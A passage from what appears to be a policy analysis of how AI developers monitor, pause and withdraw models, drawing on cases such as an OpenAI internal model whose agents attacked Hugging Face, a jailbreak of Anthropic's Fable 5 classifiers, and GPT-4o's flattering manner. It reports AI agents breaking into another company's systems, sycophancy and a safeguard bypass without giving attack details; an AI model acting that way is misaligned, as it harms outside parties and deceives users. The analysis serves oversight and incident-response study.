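Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and staff on call. About six months later, the internal team's observations failed to reach the people running the response. Regulators should therefore be wary of treating a written plan as working recourse unless the developer has rehearsed it.

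Developers have since extended the list. O'Brien and colleagues wrote about models already available to customers, but OpenAI corrected an internal one. It quarantined the model's weights, paused some training and made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which is sensible when a mistaken pause wastes a few hours of computing and a missed alert can lead to a break-in.

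Anthropic made blocking less disruptive by having the older Opus 4.8 answer requests that Fable 5's classifiers stop. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic admits that this policy has real downsides with customers. In terms of the two-stage program, Anthropic accepts those downsides before the event to lower q.

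Developers and governments still lack an agreed way to decide which jailbreaks justify a withdrawal. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score very low on added ability. A common scale could prevent some false alarms, but the companies writing it have products at stake, so governments would be wise to test it on past cases before relying on it.

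### Obstacles to withdrawal

Withdrawing a model may break products that customers have built on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that service contracts can make this worse by promising minimum uptime, and they recommend that such contracts include exceptions for emergencies. A developer also risks losing customers to a competitor that keeps its own model running. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, and the company's other models stayed available, so this was a fairly easy test of whether a developer can withdraw a model despite these pressures.

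Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who use it to protect themselves. The June order covered Mythos 5, so Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. After two weeks, on 26 June, the government approved access for a set of US organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the US and abroad.

Some users become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. GPT-4o's flattery had caused trouble in April. OpenAI had since withdrawn the worst version, but the model's agreeable manner probably still made it both riskier and harder to remove. If so, harm and recourse cost can rise together, which the safeguard example did not allow for.

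The two-period release example can include these obstacles. If withdrawing a harmful model makes users lose w times a period's benefits, hosting is worth 1.10 − 0.15w. When w is above about 1.7, waiting is better than hosting. When w is above 4, the developer would not withdraw even a harmful model, so hosting would be no better than publishing the weights. Since w tends to grow as customers come to depend on a model, hosting is most useful early on. The developer should therefore monitor most intensively in the first weeks, when withdrawing the model would still disrupt users little.

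Such incidents also harm the developer. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI's largest planned training run of the affected kind was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that the affair was costing the company millions. This harm gives a developer a reason to prevent such incidents, but it can also discourage the developer from admitting to one.

Published weights are hard to recall because so many copies exist. If Meta or OpenAI deleted their own files, anyone who already had a copy could keep using it, so withdrawal would be easy for the company but would achieve very little.

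### How much the developers could see

Developers can observe misuse of a hosted model far better than misuse of published weights, so their misuse records are not comparable. When OpenAI reported no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse, it had no usage logs for the published weights. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a model is causing serious harm. Suppose also that the developer would notice such harm 50% of the time if it hosted the model, but only 5% of the time if it had published the weights. If the developer notices nothing, the chance of harm falls to 8% for the hosted model and 14.4% for the published one. The lack of observed serious harm since the releases of LLaMA and gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence that publishing them was safe, though it is not evidence of hidden harm either.

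In the recorded cases, all four developers that tried to withdraw a hosted model or update succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two of these cases, Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica. Even if the four were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The sample is not random, because a developer that quietly left a faulty model running would not appear in the record. In all four cases, success meant stopping further use, which does not show that a developer can undo harm that has already happened.

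Most of these accounts come from the companies they describe. The Hugging Face incident is the best checked, because two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. But Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

Nobody knows what would have happened if the models had been released differently. The closest comparison is the graduates' copy of GPT-2, which shows roughly what an earlier full release would have done. Glasswing has no similar comparison. Its partners fixed real flaws, but nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have exploited if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, or how many the partners would have found with older models.

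### Where the cases fit the model

The cases are consistent with the central assumption of the two-stage program, that the first decision determines which corrections remain possible. Every successful withdrawal involved a model on the developer's own servers, and nobody recalled a published one. Yet in 2023 Meta acted as if screening applicants would give it the same control over a model as keeping it on its own servers.

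The program's treatment of information fits less well, because it assumes that the developer learns the scenario after the first stage and then picks the best correction. OpenAI had the relevant facts in late May but did not understand them until July. Two scenarios become distinguishable in the program as soon as a fact that separates them is observed, whereas in a company the right person also has to see the fact and recognise what it means. A modeller could represent this by delaying when recourse becomes possible, and then treat better internal reporting as a way to shorten the delay.

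The program also has a single planner, who chooses the tier and all later corrections, but in these cases other people often made the choice. A stranger moved LLaMA to the open tier, two graduates published a substitute for GPT-2, the US government suspended Fable 5, and ChatGPT's users got GPT-4o back. A developer can't assume that it will be allowed to make the best correction, or that it won't have to make others. It should plan for the possibility that outsiders will open a release it meant to keep closed, or close one it would have kept open.

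The program differs most from actual releases in when the first stage begins. It starts with a finished model and a choice of tier, and treats internal use as the option with the most recourse. But the only case here in which AI agents attacked another company came from internal use, while OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards. For misbehaviour, the first-stage decision comes when a developer first lets a capable model act, so the developer has to set up monitoring, isolation and the authority to stop a run before training and testing begin.
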